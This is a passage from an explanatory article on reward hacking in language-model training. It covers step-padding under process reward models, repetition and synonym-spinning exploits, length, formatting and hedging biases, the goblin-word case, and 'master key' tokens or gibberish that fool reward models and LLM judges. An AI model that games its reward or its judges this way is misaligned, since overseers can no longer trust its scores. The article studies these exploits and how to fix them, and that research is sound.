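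BM25 also adjusts for length by using a larger k in the denominator for longer pages. At a common setting, k rises from 1.2 for a page of average length to 2.1 for a page twice as long. This barely lowers the score of a heavily stuffed page, since 100 mentions still score 2.15. Dumping gets around the ceiling because the ceiling applies to each word separately, so a page that lists a thousand different words can earn some credit on a thousand different queries.

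### Empty steps under a process reward model

PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, which limits the reward for any single step, but if training adds the scores up, nothing limits the number of steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) showed that a policy can learn to raise its total reward by repeating steps and padding its answers.

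They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a success reward of 5, each step also earned its PRM score, and the usual KL penalty applied. The PRM was trained on automatic labels, which marked a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. An empty step can easily pass this test because the model writing the continuations can still solve the problem.

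The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which contained no calculation but scored 0.98 and 0.97. As the answers grew longer, the steps shrank to single words and emoji. These late steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 in the example, yet the return for the whole answer came to 146.42. Solving the problem adds 5, about as much as 42 steps scoring 0.12 each. The success reward depended only on the final answer, so the filler did not reduce it, much as hidden text did not drive visitors away from a spammer's page.

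Gao and colleagues then compared several rewards by measuring accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model always chose its most probable next token.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 |
| Success reward and a whole-answer reward model | 30.57 |
| Success reward and raw PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 |
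| Success reward and normalized PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 |
| Success reward and normalized PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 |
| Success reward and PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Success reward and PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Success reward and PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

One epoch (a single pass through the training questions) with raw PRM scores left the model far worse than before training. Normalizing the scores delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The whole-answer reward model was also a learned proxy, but it neither harmed nor helped the model. It may have been harmless because a policy can receive its score only once per answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that it didn't help because training already checked each answer for correctness.

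Two obvious fixes are to subtract a fixed penalty for each step and to divide the total score by the number of steps. To test them, the researchers took a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and padded it by hand. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done." to one copy, repeated a middle step in another and repeated the last sentence in a third. With the fixed penalty, all three kinds of padding could still score higher than the original solution, because any added step that scores above the penalty raises the total. Dividing by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times, because an average rises whenever an added step scores above it. If three steps score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, their average is 0.75, and five more copies of the last one raise it to 0.875.

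### Clip and Delta

The two mechanisms that worked both put a ceiling on the total. Write p_k for the PRM's score after step k. Clip chooses a threshold η and gives the step the reward

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.12 gets −0.78. No step can get a positive reward, so extra steps cannot raise the total, and the one-word steps in the example would lower it.

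Delta subtracts from each score the score of the following step. For a solution of K steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no PRM reward because the success reward already covers it. In a solution of five steps, the rewards add up to

$$(p_1-p_2)+(p_2-p_3)+(p_3-p_4)+p_4 = p_1$$

Under Delta, the step rewards for a 500-step solution also add up to p₁, the first step's score, which cannot exceed 1. The success reward is added to that total. The scores cancel as in *RED*, but with the signs reversed, so the first score remains instead of the last. Because the policy chooses the first step, Delta does not strictly preserve the best policy as the shaping theorem requires, but the policy can gain little by exploiting a single step.

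The same cancellation applies from any later point. The return from step k is p_k plus the success reward, so it includes that step's own score but not the scores of later steps. Adding more steps therefore no longer raises the return, although the PRM's scores still have some influence on the choice of each step. Suppose a filler step would score 0.97 and a useful one 0.93, a difference of 0.04. With a success reward of 5, the useful step is the better choice if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.8 percentage points.

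The evidence that adding up raw scores does harm is much stronger than the evidence that adding up repaired scores helps. Gao and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the success reward alone, using Clip and Delta together changed results on MATH by between a loss of 0.42 points and a gain of 0.86, which is 43 of the 5,000 test problems. The results were somewhat better when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always taking the most probable token.

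### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

In *Stop Summation* (April 2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues proposed replacing the sum with a minimum. They start from the other common use of PRMs, picking the best of several finished solutions. There, researchers usually judge a solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin everything that depends on it. Training normally adds up the same scores, so it optimizes the policy for a different goal from the one for which the PRM had proved useful.

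Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and two filler steps scoring 0.95 each are inserted before the last one.

| Rule | Original solution | With two filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Clip with η = 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the minimum rule, the policy can improve its score only by improving the step that scored 0.6, or by avoiding it.

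Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE. If r_t is the PRM's score for step t and w is the position of the worst step, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The steps before the lowest-scoring one are also blamed for its score because they led to it. Later steps receive no credit or blame because they could not have changed that score.

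Training also encourages different kinds of steps depending on the rule. In one of their training examples, the problem is to rotate one complex number around another. The policy wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of working, some of them wrong. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The last column uses a smoothed version of the minimum, and neither return includes a baseline or a KL penalty.

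| Step | PRM score | Return under the sum | Return under the smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (working) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (working) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (working) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (working) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (working) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
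| 9 (working) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training strongly reinforces the planning and discourages every step of the working, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored well. Planning makes few claims that could be wrong, so it is less likely than working to receive negative scores. After enough such updates, the policy only plans and never solves the problem. The smoothed minimum discourages all nine steps, as a reward for correct answers would after a failed attempt. Its largest penalty falls on step 5, the first mistake.

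To smooth the minimum, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Low scores get the largest weights, and as T approaches 0 the sum approaches the exact minimum. The example uses T = 1, and the training runs used T = 0.1. Developers can leave the rest of their training code unchanged. However, the smoothing restores a little of the incentive to add filler steps. At T = 0.1, the solution with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.635. Adding two filler steps at 0.95 raises this to 0.651, and adding a hundred raises it to 0.86. If one step scores −0.7, a hundred fillers make almost no difference, so the incentive matters only for solutions in which the PRM finds no serious mistake.

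### Results and exploits under the minimum rule

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on human judgments of individual steps. With its scores summed, training collapsed at step 25 of reinforcement learning, even when the policy also received verifiable rewards. By step 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% for the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to around 30%. An unusually weak PRM does not explain the collapse, because on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, theirs did slightly better than the best model that the benchmark's creators had reported.

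With the minimum rule, the same model reached 49.3% when trained on PRM scores alone and 48.3% on verifiable rewards alone. The best result, 53.3%, came from using PRM scores on all of the roughly 8,000 problems and adding verifiable rewards on about 800 of them. On one benchmark, the runs with PRM scores matched the accuracy of the run with verifiable rewards alone in about 30% as many steps.

Most of the combined reward's lead comes from one small benchmark, AMC23. On its 40 problems, the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards 60% each, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averaged 46.0%, PRM scores 45.4% and verifiable rewards 45.3%. The combined reward also beat the next best reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points on two other starting models, so it probably helps, though by less than the headline figure.

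The researchers observed three kinds of reward hacking. The first was planning without solving. For example, one answer laid out seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculated anything.

The second was writing the whole answer as one step. Their software treated a blank line as the end of a step, and one way of computing the advantage penalized answers with more steps. The policy learned to stop writing blank lines, so the PRM had only one very long step to score. Whenever the text itself determines where the scored pieces begin and end, the policy controls how many there are. They fixed this by computing the baseline per token instead of per step.

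The third was an irrelevant or empty answer, such as "Thank you," which appeared at about step 270 in the run that used the minimum rule without verifiable rewards.

Verifiable rewards did not prevent repetition either. In another run, the researchers combined both kinds of reward and doubled the weight of the PRM scores. At step 361, some of the answers that the verifier marked correct became long and highly repetitive, and by step 365 training had collapsed. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution followed by pages of repetition, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like it.

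Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive answers a reward of 0, using a measure of how much of an answer's text matched other parts of it word for word. The policy then began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the measure missed, and training still collapsed. Web spammers had used the same trick, known as article spinning, against search engines that penalized duplicate pages. They replaced words in a copied article with synonyms, often by machine, so that it no longer matched the original.

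### Repetition in later experiments

Repetition remained the typical failure in later work. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step rewards without verifiable rewards. One run used an ordinary PRM, and another used a variant that learns to rank steps. In both runs, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell. The share of two-word and three-word sequences that had already appeared in the same answer came close to 100%. One answer about an arithmetic sequence repeated the phrase "Let's solve the first 9 terms" and ended in a column of the word "Let".

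Their own reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = \log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

The training method still adds up these rewards, but each is the logarithm of a step's estimated probability of being right, so none can be positive. The total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the entire solution is correct. If the model gives each filler step a 1% chance of being the first mistake, a hundred of them cut that estimate to about 37% of what it was. Zhang and colleagues saw no comparable repetition with this reward. Training with this reward and no verifiable rewards reached 77.8% on 500 MATH problems, against 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.2% for verifiable rewards alone. Addition is therefore harmless if the parts cannot be positive or if they add up to one score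 for the whole answer, and both conditions hold here.

Padding can also raise the reward when the policy receives it only once. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) describes training a generative reward model, which compares two answers by writing a critique and then naming the better one. The researchers rewarded critiques that resembled those of human reviewers. At first they measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the critique also makes. Adding a point can never lower recall, so the model learned to make far too many points. The reward rose, but performance on benchmarks fell. Dumping worked on search engines for the same reason, since every extra word was another chance of a match.

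Wang and colleagues changed the measure to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critique's own points that match the human's. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model matches one of them and adds three others. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states the matching point four more times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 5/8 and F1 to 0.56, above the 0.5 that earns the extra reward. They responded by instructing the judge, a language model, to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. Their reward had a fixed maximum and came at the end of the output, but the model could still exploit it because the score depended on a count that the model could increase.

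### Bounded rewards for whole answers

In ordinary RLHF, the score for a whole answer usually has no upper limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether a limit would help. They compared each answer's score r with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt, and trained on

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

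or on the average of this value over several reference answers. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Like the BM25 term, it rises quickly at first and then flattens. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993.

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, with PPO for one epoch, and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. After adjusting for length, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons and the model trained on bounded scores won 70.8%. A fixed ceiling on scores reduced hacking, but limiting each score to within one standard deviation of the running average did not help, probably because the average rises as the policy finds higher scores,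 which raises the limit too.

Bounded scores helped by making it much easier to stop training at the right moment. When the researchers compared the best checkpoint from each run, the win rate was 70.5% with raw scores and 69.4% with bounded scores, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have lost nothing by using raw scores.

Fu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to PPO's value function, which has difficulty learning to predict very large rewards. GRPO has no value function, and in their setting it showed no reward hacking even with unbounded scores, so the result may not apply to every training method. They also expect hacking to appear if training continues long enough. For a given reference answer, the bounded reward ranks answers in the same order as the raw score, so an exploit that gets the highest raw score still gets the highest reward, but by a smaller margin.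 Similarly, BM25 ranks a page with 100 mentions of "omelet" above one with 10 when that is the only word in the query.

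## Length, formatting, hedges and stock phrases

A reward model that scores only complete answers can still teach the policy small habits. Under GRPO, answers containing a habit that raises the score have a positive advantage on average, whereas the advantages for an unrelated habit cancel out over many answers. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt contain bold type and score 0.3 higher on average than the rest. Before scaling, the average advantage is +0.15 for answers with bold type and −0.15 for those without, so training makes bold type more common even if readers gain nothing from it.

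The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many human criteria into one number. A policy can also produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

### Length

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). To separate length from other features, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also had a panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compare the trained model's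 answers with the starting model's.

| Data | Tokens per answer, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The last column comes from an experiment in which they replaced the reward model with the formula

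$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 earns 0.5. This formula knows nothing about the question, yet the policy trained on it did about as well as the one trained on human preferences.

Even if the simulated annotators favour long answers, that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped. Repetitive filler would have moved the policy far from the starting model, so the policy could add length with less penalty by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and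 from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

The preference data had only a slight bias towards longer answers. The reward model trained on WebGPT amplified this bias, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words against 171. An older model based on DeBERTa, a text-reading neural network, did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated against verbosity, ranked the wrong answer first more often when the correct one was padded. On a broader benchmark, however,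 one of these newer models still tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.27), though some of that may reflect the real value of fuller answers.

Search engineers had overcorrected for length thirty years earlier. Long documents match more queries because they contain more words, so a common remedy was to divide each document's score by a measure of its size. In *Pivoted Document Length Normalization* (1996), Amit Singhal, Chris Buckley and Mandar Mitra showed that this retrieved short documents more often than their relevance justified, and they weakened the correction to reduce this bias.

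### Lists, bold type and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured formatting bias in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that used a given pattern, removed the pattern and asked judges to compare the two versions, with 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge with no formatting preference would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) | Exclamation mark (%) | Link (%) |
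|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |

The first judge is a general language model from OpenAI, and the others are open models built to score answers. All four strongly favour bold type but differ on emoji, so an exploit that works on one judge may fail on another. ArmoRM rates several qualities of the content and then combines the ratings, which may explain why it shows little preference for lists or emoji, though it still strongly favours bold type.

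A small amount of data can bias a reward model toward formatting. Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 preference pairs with the formatted answers filtered out. A reward model trained on these chose bold type 57.5% of the time and lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs that favored bold type, or 0.7% of the data, raised the rate for bold type to 88%. Adding the same share of pairs that favored lists raised the rate for lists to 77.5%, and adding only 100 raised it to 71.5%.

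The policies they then trained with these reward models used more bold type and lists than before, even when the reward model came from the filtered data. The habit grew more under methods that repeatedly sampled and scored new answers from the changing policy than under a method that scored one batch of answers at the start. With repeated sampling, a first round of 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as the single batch did with 60,000.

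Some of these preferences reflect human taste. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it nearly as often, and the models' rankings differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the rankings differed in more than half of cases.

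The training data explains part of the gap. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers, annotators chose the structured one 65.5% of the time when only one had structure. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, only a slight preference. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The questions were short and in English, and a language model wrote the exaggerated versions, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary use.

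### Hedges and confident wording

The evidence on hedging seems contradictory. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that OpenAI's InstructGPT, one of the first models trained by RLHF to follow instructions, sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed factors such as the density of the ball, and ended with outcomes ranging from a cracked pumpkin to an obliterated one. The researchers suspected this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one doesn't know. Labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

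Later tests found that reward models scored confident wording above hedged wording. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, followed by replies that opened in different ways. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so annotators disliked hedges but did not especially like emphatic confidence.

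In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models favoured the higher score, even on answers that a benchmark marked as the worse of two. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of wrong answers, all five of their reward models preferred the same wrong answers without it. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

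Both findings can hold, partly because a reward model learns the preferences of its own labellers, and OpenAI's labellers had been told to value humility. The studies also concern different kinds of wording. The pumpkin answer states flatly that prediction is impossible, without an "I think" or "I'm not sure", and then covers every outcome, which makes it long and hard to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested something similar by rewriting answers to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, and reward models chose the vague version much more often than people did. The researchers suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because they are harder to show false.

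A policy could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping "I'm not sure" and also by avoiding any claim specific enough to be wrong. None of these researchers scored both kinds of wording with the same reward model, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Dropping hedges matters because readers take plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening of an AI's answer and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. People relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that opened with an expression of certainty. When the answer opened with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

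Current models still hedge too little to warn readers of wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64% for hedged ones, so a missing hedge is poor evidence that an answer is right. These figures do not measure how much of the problem comes from reward training.

Developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Suppose a policy states a confidence c along with its answer, and training subtracts the Brier penalty (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected penalty is

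$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2$$

which is lowest at c = p. A policy that is right 60% of the time expects a penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it claims certainty. A reward for correctness alone takes nothing away for false certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several such schemes on small open models. Two schemes based on the Brier penalty left a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model well calibrated, while schemes closer to rewarding correctness alone left it overconfident. The trend was similar on other models and datasets, apart from one case in which many answers broke the required format.

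### Goblins and other overused words

A reward can also favour a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but this caused little alarm at the time.

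The creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

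The instruction alone did not explain why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Creature metaphors are playful, so it makes some sense that a reward for playfulness favoured them, but it kept favouring the same few creatures.

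Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and described a loop that could strengthen it. Rewarding outputs that contain the word makes the model use it more often, and developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also contained suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

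OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The company does not report retraining the same model without the reward, but the audit, the timing and the parallel rise under both instructions together make a strong case. The audit also shows how to find such a fault once somebody suspects a particular word. Finding it without a suspected word is harder, because a model can use "goblin" without failing any ordinary quality test.

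The best-known overused word is probably "delve". Kobak and colleagues counted words in more than 14 million biomedical abstracts for *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, and found "delves" more than 20 times as often in 2024 as expected from earlier years. From a wider set of such words, they estimated that language models had helped write at least a tenth of that year's abstracts. The cause is less clear than in the goblin case. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the training text or the network design was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with a role for RLHF, but in an online experiment people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other overused words.

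Reward models can also favour or penalize the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of the writing of ten language models, and compared this with the answers' rewards. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual pairs of reward model and language model. A reward model trained largely on machine-written answers may reward phrases because they are common in its training data.

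### Searching for high-scoring text

Another way to find favoured tokens is to try all of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025) tested reward models by scoring every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models based on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3, including emoji, fragments of code and blank space. Sorting the scores ranks the tokens from best to worst. Reward models built for similar purposes produced quite different rankings, and they tended to overvalue common tokens. The rankings show how each token scores as a complete answer, which may differ from its effect in the middle of a long one.

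For checkable tasks, the scorer is often a language model that compares an answer with a reference solution. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found "master key" responses that such judges accept although they contain no answer. A single colon or the word "Solution" can be enough. A policy in training found a similar exploit in the "Thank you" that Cheng and colleagues saw under the minimum rule. A rule-based checker would stop the master keys but would also reject more correct answers, because it judged mathematics less accurately than the language models Zhao and colleagues tested. Zhao and colleagues instead trained new judges to resist empty answers. The largest reached 95.2% accuracy on one public benchmark and 86.8% on a harder one, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

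Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for unreadable text that reward models score highly. They had a language model write answers, replaced each token with another according to a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary, and used GRPO to train the language model on the scores a reward model gave the shuffled text. In a second version, they decoded one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary, which also produces nonsense. The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

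| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

The reward model gives random nonsense low scores, so it does not fail on all unfamiliar text. But training, using only the reward model's scores, produced particular nonsense that scores more than twice as high as a good answer. This nonsense is made up of repeated fragments and tokens from several languages.

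An ordinary training run would probably not end up there, because it starts from fluent text and a KL penalty keeps it close to that text. These researchers removed the penalty and used the shuffle to start the search among gibberish. Their result still shows that scoring the whole answer does not by itself limit what an exploit can look like.

### Evaluation at equal length and style

The judges that compare finished models share many of these biases, so a policy can exploit its reward model and still look better in tests. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare models' answers with those of a reference model, now reports a length-controlled win rate. Its designers fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the question and the difference in length, and use it to compute what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang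 and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that this raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena's users also prefer some kinds of formatting. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added response length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists to the statistical model behind the ranking. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini then fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model and again with one corrected for bold type and lists. With the corrected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up two places to first, and Llama 3 70B dropped three places to fifth.

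These adjustments assume that length and formatting have no value of their own. If a question needs a long answer, or a recipe reads better as a list, the adjustment removes reward that the response deserved.

### Debiased reward models

The simplest fix for length bias is a length penalty, but Singhal and colleagues found that it worked badly. On two of their three datasets, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. On the third, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained normally. Balancing the WebGPT preferences by length reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the resulting reward model predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Adding pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different question worked better. It reduced the correlation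 to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, called heads. During training, the sum of the two has to predict human preferences, while extra terms push one head to follow length and the other to ignore it. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea for formatting. If n counts the bold words or list items in each answer, r_A is the quality head, r_D is the format head and ρ is correlation, the extra term to minimize is

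$$|\rho(r_A, n)| - \rho(r_D, n)$$

It is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with the formatting and the format score follows it perfectly.

Chen and colleagues compared fixes by plotting a judge's score against average answer length for many training runs, so a method counted as better only if it scored higher at the same length. On this measure, a two-head reward model beat ordinary reward models, even when the ordinary models had a larger search for good settings. A length penalty helped less than the two-head model, and capping the reward helped only with careful tuning. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short, but it also kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its score.

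For formatting, Zhang and colleagues compared using two heads with deleting every preference pair that contained bold type or a list. The last four columns show accuracy on parts of RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above.

| Reward model | Chooses bold (%) | Chooses lists (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
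| Two heads | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Both methods removed the bias, but deletion threw out 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at everything else. The two heads needed an adjustment to work for bold type, which is so rare that many training batches contained none, making the correlation unstable. The researchers therefore grouped formatted answers together and skipped the extra term in batches without any.

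Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples instead. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate it, and kept the original preference. The new training data therefore included many jargon-filled or vague answers marked as rejected. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For list structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had rewarded lists about as much as people favored them and now rewarded them less. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the improvement or the damage.

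Correcting a reward model's biases can also change its preferences for features that nobody targeted. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had trained further on data designed to remove several biases. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the reward model's internal representation of each answer. They averaged the representations of verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. For an answer with representation h, the edited reward model computes its score from

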